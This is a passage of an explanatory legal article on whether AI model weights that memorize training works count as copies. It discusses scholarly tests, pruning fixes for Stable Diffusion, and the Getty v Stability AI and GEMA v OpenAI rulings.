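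Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that a developer can refuse certain prompts or compare outputs with a database of protected works. These measures can prevent regurgitation, but the model has still memorized the work. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on whether a memorized copy is illegal, which is a separate question because US law permits some copying as fair use. In 2025, two federal judges held that copying works to train language models was fair use, but their rulings covered the copies made for training, not any copy left in the weights.

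### How easily the work has to come out

In the later article *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley and Cooper find little guidance in the statute or earlier cases, because copyright law has never had to decide whether information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. They expect courts to hold that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They think this result is unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these disputes, including the artists' suit against Stability AI described below, but had no clients as of July 2026.

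Their article is about language models, which choose their words partly by chance and may produce a memorized passage on some attempts but not others. Stable Diffusion's memorized prompts are a simpler case because chance has little effect on the images they produce. If a court applied the test to images, the unedited version 1.4 would probably count as containing the pictures that these prompts reproduce.

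A pruned model is a harder case. Suppose a photographer finds that version 1.4 reproduces her picture from its caption, and the developer silences the four neurons that trigger the copy, so that the caption now produces a new picture. A skilled person may still be able to recover the photograph by searching for a text embedding that produces it, as Kowalczuk and colleagues did with pruned models. Because this search is hardly straightforward, a court using Lemley and Cooper's test would probably find that the pruned model no longer contains a copy. The model would still contain one under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which counts reconstruction by any means.

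If the person who found the embedding published it, anyone could load it and get the photograph. The file would be small, since the embedding is 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Extraction would then be easy, even though the weights had not changed. It would be odd if the legal status of the developer's weights depended on what a stranger posted later.

The toothpick objection is also stronger here than it was for captions. The embedding has 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the compressed picture, so some of the picture's detail could come from the embedding rather than the weights. A court would need to know whether the same search can also produce photographs that were never in the training data. If it can, recovering the photographer's picture is weak evidence that the weights contain a copy of it.

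Pruning could also fail the easier test. Di and colleagues found that copied foregrounds often survive pruning. If the model still generates the face from a portrait when given its caption, a substantial portion of the work remains easy to extract.

The table extends the thought experiment to other fixes.

| Fix | If only outputs can infringe | If the weights are a copy when extraction is easy | If the weights are a copy when any reconstruction is possible |
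|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling-time fix on a hosted service | Enough if it works | Uncertain | Not enough |
| Sampling-time fix for downloaded weights | Enough only while users run it | Not enough | Not enough |
| Pruning | Enough if it stops the copies | Probably enough | Not enough if the image is recoverable |
| Retraining without the image or its duplicates | Enough | Enough | Enough |

It is unclear whether the hosted service's model contains a copy under the middle test, because customers can't easily extract the image but the company can, using the unedited weights on its servers. A court would have to decide whose access matters.

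### Getty Images v Stability AI

The English case dealt directly with Stable Diffusion's weights, but on a narrow claim. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had dropped its complaint about outputs, as described earlier. It had also dropped its complaint about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Its only remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies rather than making them.

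The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits importing or distributing "an article" that is an "infringing copy" if the person doing so knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An imported article can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the weights in the UK would have been an infringement because training required copies of its photographs on Amazon's servers. It did not argue that the weights stored the photographs.

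Stability AI answered that an article must be a physical object, and that an infringing copy must be a copy. In her High Court judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the first point. The Act covers storage "in any medium", which she read to include cloud storage, even though it did not exist in 1988. A downloaded file can therefore be an article.

She accepted the second point. In an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, a memory chip had held copied data for a fraction of a second, and the court treated the chip as an infringing copy for that time only. She held that Stable Diffusion's weights were different because they had never contained a copy of Getty's works. Training had altered the weights, but they were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", so the claim failed.

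Part of the evidence for this came from Professor Brox, one of the technical experts, who pointed out that the LAION-5B collection takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4 fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes. The file is about 64,000 times smaller, so it can't store all the training images, but it could easily hold a few. At two bytes per number, 100 compressed pictures would take up about 3.3 megabytes, or about 0.1% of the file.

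The experts also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures "nearly identical" to training images. The technical primer agreed for the trial explains that a network can use part of its weights to memorize individual images. Joanna Smith noted this evidence but found none that the model had memorized any of Getty's works. Her decision therefore leaves open what a court should do about a photograph that the weights can be shown to reproduce.

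Parts of the judgment could help the owner of such a photograph. If she persuaded a court that the weights contain her picture, it would not matter that the file is intangible. Joanna Smith also found that downloading the model to a computer in the UK counts as importing it, but using it on a server abroad does not. On this reading, a developer who releases the weights risks a claim that it could avoid by hosting them abroad.

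The judgment also suggests that actually removing the photograph from a file would change the file's legal status, because an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. It does not settle whether pruning removes the photograph in this sense or only makes it harder to retrieve.

Getty obtained permission to appeal on all its grounds. In the order of 16 December 2025 in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), High Court judge Joanna Smith described the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model as a new and important question on which reasonable lawyers may differ. She also had the order state that Getty had abandoned its claims about outputs and training, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*,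 which the law firm Pinsent Masons published in the week of the hearing. The High Court's reading stands unless the Court of Appeal decides otherwise.

A win for Getty would make repairs less useful, because its argument concerns how Stability AI made the weights, whether or not they memorized anything. Pruning a photograph out of the weights would not change how they were made, so the developer could avoid the problem only by training a new model on images it had permission to use.

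### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the English judgment, on 11 November 2025, a court in Munich reached the opposite conclusion about a language model. GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* quotes the court's finding that "both the memorisation in the language models" and the reproduction of the lyrics in the chatbot's answers infringed copyright.

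Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, simple prompts, such as a question about a song's refrain, were enough to retrieve the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the model held the lyrics in fixed form, as EU law requires for a reproduction. It rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model.

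This last point would help photographers, who also can't identify which numbers in the model make up a particular picture. Even NeMo finds only the neurons that trigger a copy.

A German copyright exception allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the Munich court held that the exception does not cover memorization. GEMA won most of what it asked for, including an injunction, disclosure and damages. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) adds that the court dismissed a separate claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed.

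The English and German decisions conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed that a model reproduced particular works, while Getty did not allege that the weights contained its photographs. The Munich court also relied on how easily the model produced the lyrics, which is close to the test that Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to apply. A photographer whose picture appears whenever someone types its caption would have evidence much like GEMA's. Effective pruning would make her case harder to prove.

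The Munich ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the first court referred to a Hungarian case about Google's chatbot Gemini, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice is to clarify some of the same questions. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court has suggested Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright. Liability for responses gives developers a reason to block copies, but doesn't by itself require them to change the weights.

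### Cases in the United States

When Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, American courts had not decided whether a model's weights are a copy. Some had rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an infringing derivative work of everything in its training data. One did so in 2023, in a suit that the artist Sarah Andersen and others brought against Stability AI and other companies, but its ruling did not settle whether the weights contain a copy of a particular image that the model can reproduce.

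Getty is also suing Stability AI in California over more than 12 million photographs. On 23 April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson allowed most of that suit to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal*, 2026) but dismissed one of the seven counts (Weld, *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed*, 2026). At this stage a judge considers only whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the weights contain Getty's photographs.

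The artists' case will also take time. On 28 September 2026, Judge William Orrick postponed the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). Summary judgment lets a judge decide issues without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute.

### Distributing old weights and repairing them

A court ruling that old weights contain a copy would not necessarily require anyone to repair them. The English provisions prohibit certain dealings with an infringing copy, such as distributing it or possessing it in the course of a business. A developer could stop distributing the file without publishing a repaired one. In the December order, Joanna Smith noted that all versions of the relevant models had been retired.

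An injunction would not necessarily lead to a repair either. A company ordered to stop infringing can withdraw its model instead, and may prefer to if repair is expensive. Withdrawal or repair would limit future infringement but would not cancel liability for copies the company had already distributed.

Each person who passes on the old file could also be separately liable. In England, this would depend partly on what they do with the file and what they know. The ban on importing infringing copies excludes private and domestic use, so it would not cover a hobbyist who downloads old weights to use at home, but an illustrator who keeps them on a studio computer possesses them in the course of a business. If the developer published a repaired version with a notice about the memorized photograph, the illustrator and the websites that host the old file might have reason to believe that it was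 an infringing copy. A repair could therefore put legal pressure on people to stop using the old weights, although these rules would not oblige the developer to make one.

The repair might itself require permission, because a developer normally has to copy an old file to edit it, and if the file contains the photograph, so does the copy. But on Joanna Smith's reasoning, the finished file would be an infringing copy only if it contained the photograph itself, even if the developer had made it from an infringing copy.
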